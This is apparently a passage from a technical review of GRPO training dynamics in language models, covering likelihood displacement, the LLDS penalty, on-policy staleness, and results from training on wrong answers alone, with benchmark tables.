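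The rising entropy also suggests that squeezing isn't the main mechanism. Squeezing moves probability to the most likely tokens, which lowers entropy. Entropy rises when training repeatedly lowers the probability of tokens that were likely, such as those in the good first queries here.

### Does preventing the falls prevent the collapse?

The most direct evidence comes from a penalty called LLDS, which Deng, Li and colleagues added to the GRPO loss. Let $\Delta_k$ be the fall in the log-probability of token $k$ since the model generated the response. For each block of text that the model writes between searches, the penalty is proportional to

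$$\mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_k\Delta_k>0\Big]\,\sum_k\max(0,\Delta_k)$$

The LLDS penalty applies only if the block as a whole has become less likely, and it counts only the tokens whose likelihood fell. For instance, if the log-likelihoods of two tokens fall by 0.5 and 0.1 and that of a third rises by 0.2, the penalty is 0.6. If the third rose by 0.7 instead, there would be no penalty. LLDS covers responses with an advantage of zero or more.

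A three-billion-parameter model collapsed at around step 200 without the penalty and at around step 220 with a penalty weight of 0.01, but it was still stable at step 500 with a weight of 0.2. All four Qwen models tested collapsed within 300 steps under ordinary GRPO, and LLDS prevented this in each. The table shows the average share of exactly correct answers on seven question-answering datasets.

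| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 33.6% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.6% | 48.3% |

The GRPO scores come from the best checkpoint before collapse, so they don't include the damage from the collapse. For Qwen2.5-3B, a version with a weaker penalty on the final answer reached 44.0%, because the model learned to search more than once as well as training more stably.

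These results show that limiting falls in likelihood can stabilize GRPO. They don't show that wrong responses in the same group cause the falls, because LLDS limits falls from any source and also keeps the model closer to its recent state. Comparing LLDS with a general penalty on change, tuned to the same strength, would help separate the effect of limiting falls from the effect of keeping the model close to its recent state.

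Other researchers attribute the instability to differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them, or to excessive weight on wrong responses that the model was very unlikely to produce. Deng, Li and colleagues object that neither explains why PPO remains stable. PPO's critic may help by giving a good first search a higher advantage than the wrong answer that follows it, whereas GRPO gives both the same advantage.

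### Were the samples still on-policy?

A strictly on-policy method takes one step on each batch of samples and then generates new ones. GRPO often splits a batch into mini-batches and takes a step on each, so the later steps use samples from a slightly older model. All the full training runs discussed here did this, including the runs that trained on wrong answers alone in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) and *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025).

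| Experiments | Batch | Mini-batch | Updates per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng, Ren and colleagues, 0.5B model | 32 | 16 | 2 |
| Deng, Ren and colleagues, larger models | 256 | 64 | 4 |
| Deng, Li and colleagues | 512 | 256 | 2 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1,024 | 256 | 4 |
| Tang, Zhan and colleagues | 512 | 32 | 16 |

The samples in the single-update tests were fully on-policy, because the model generated the answers and then took one training step on them. Correct answers still gained little or lost probability, so lazy likelihood displacement doesn't require stale samples.

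Stale samples may still have contributed to the collapse in search agents. The clipped loss multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling, and sets no upper limit on this ratio when the advantage is negative. If the probability of a token in a wrong response rises from 0.001 to 0.01 before its update, the token gets ten times the usual downward push.

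LLDS also requires more than one update per batch. If the old probabilities come from the model that generated the batch, every $\Delta_k$ is zero at the first update, so the penalty has no gradient. It can act only at the second update, to counter drops in probability caused by the first. It would do nothing in a strictly on-policy run, so its success doesn't show that strictly on-policy GRPO would collapse or that LLDS could prevent it.

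### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues found that a model trained only on negative gradients improved, which suggests that these gradients do more than hold correct answers back. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems, sampling eight answers to each, and updated it using only the correct answers, only the wrong ones, or both. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct.

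| Training | MATH, k=1 | MATH, k=256 | AIME 2025, k=1 | AIME 2025, k=256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

Training on wrong answers alone came close to GRPO with one answer per problem and matched or beat it with 256. On AIME 2025, the difference at $k=256$ is only one problem out of 30. The drop after training on correct answers alone is clearer, because it also appears on the much larger MATH test set.

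Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to the softmax gradient. A negative step shifts probability toward alternatives that were already likely under the model. Tokens with a probability near 1 hardly move, which protects basic grammar and vocabulary. Once the model stops making mistakes on a problem, the updates on that problem stop.

The same gradient term produces the squeezing effect, but the outcome depends on which token training pushes down, as the steps against A and D in the four-answer example showed. The model's own wrong answers consist mostly of tokens to which it gave high probability, so pushing them down tends to spread probability out.

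Experiments by Tang, Zhan and colleagues support this distinction. Entropy rose when they strengthened the penalty on the most likely tokens in wrong answers, but fell, as squeezing predicts, when they strengthened it on the least likely ones.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues got less favourable results from training on wrong answers alone. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised the reward, but less than training on both correct and wrong answers. With a Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, using either kind alone damaged its reasoning. With Qwen3-8B-Base, training on wrong answers alone made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled characters. They attribute this to repeatedly moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones appear, and conclude that Zhu and colleagues' finding holds only for certain models.

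They also used different training problems and four times as many updates per batch. Stale samples could therefore explain part of the disagreement, but the two sets of runs differ in too many ways to tell.

### How both findings can hold

Lazy likelihood displacement concerns particular correct answers, so it can occur even while accuracy rises, because accuracy depends on the total probability of all correct answers. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, with 100 correct answers that each have a probability of 0.005. Training then raises the success rate to 60%, but spreads that probability over 200 correct answers, including the original 100, at 0.003 each. Each original answer has lost 40% of its probability.

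In a test by Deng, Ren and colleagues, removing the negative gradients raised the likelihood of many sampled correct answers but didn't improve accuracy over a full run. Making an answer more likely adds little if the model already gives it often, and doing so can make other ways of solving the problem less likely.

Those rarer solutions matter most when the model gets many attempts. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, it has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training lowers the success rate to 0.02%, that chance drops to 5%, while average single-attempt accuracy hardly changes. This would explain why training on correct answers alone improves pass@1 but lowers pass@256.

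The proposed remedies are also more compatible than they first appear. Zhu and colleagues got their best overall results by keeping the full penalty on wrong answers and multiplying the reward for correct ones by 0.1. Tang, Zhan and colleagues found that giving negative advantages twice the weight of positive ones worked best on validation problems. NTHR weakens the penalty only on selected tokens, and weakening it on all tokens made the model worse. Negative gradients therefore seem useful overall in mathematics, even though the penalty on some tokens is misplaced.

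The decline in likelihood seen in search agents is not a general result of GRPO. In Zhu and colleagues' mathematics runs, GRPO gradually lowered entropy, so the model became more confident in its own answers. In the search runs, entropy rose until training collapsed. Search agents may be more vulnerable because more of the penalty falls on good steps.

### Which wrong answers to use

In *ANCORA*, Yang (2026) reports that the output format of Kimina-Prover, a 72-billion-parameter model for writing formal proofs, collapsed early in GRPO training, and that its developers responded by randomly discarding some of the samples with negative advantages. Yang expects similar trouble wherever only a tiny share of possible outputs is valid, as in formal proofs and strictly typed code. *ANCORA* instead begins with SFT on the model's own verified outputs, which raised the share of valid outputs from 0.4%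 to 26.6% before the main reinforcement learning. Yang's experiments used one three-billion-parameter model and single runs, and he describes his account of how negative samples interfere as plausible but unproven.

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) takes the opposite approach, seeking more convincing wrong answers. It cites a 2025 finding by Hamdan and Yuret that a model learns substantially more from near misses than from random wrong answers. Its method, reverse GRPO, trains a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning, then uses those answers to improve the main model. Because they come from another model, the answers are off-policy, like the dispreferred responses in many DPO datasets.

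The wrong answers that Deng, Ren and colleagues found on the questions with the smallest gains were also near misses. A near miss may be informative because it differs from a correct answer mainly in the mistake, but the same similarity spreads the penalty to correct answers. Discarding near misses would protect the likelihood of correct answers but lose useful training data. NTHR instead keeps them and reduces the penalty on the steps they share with correct answers.
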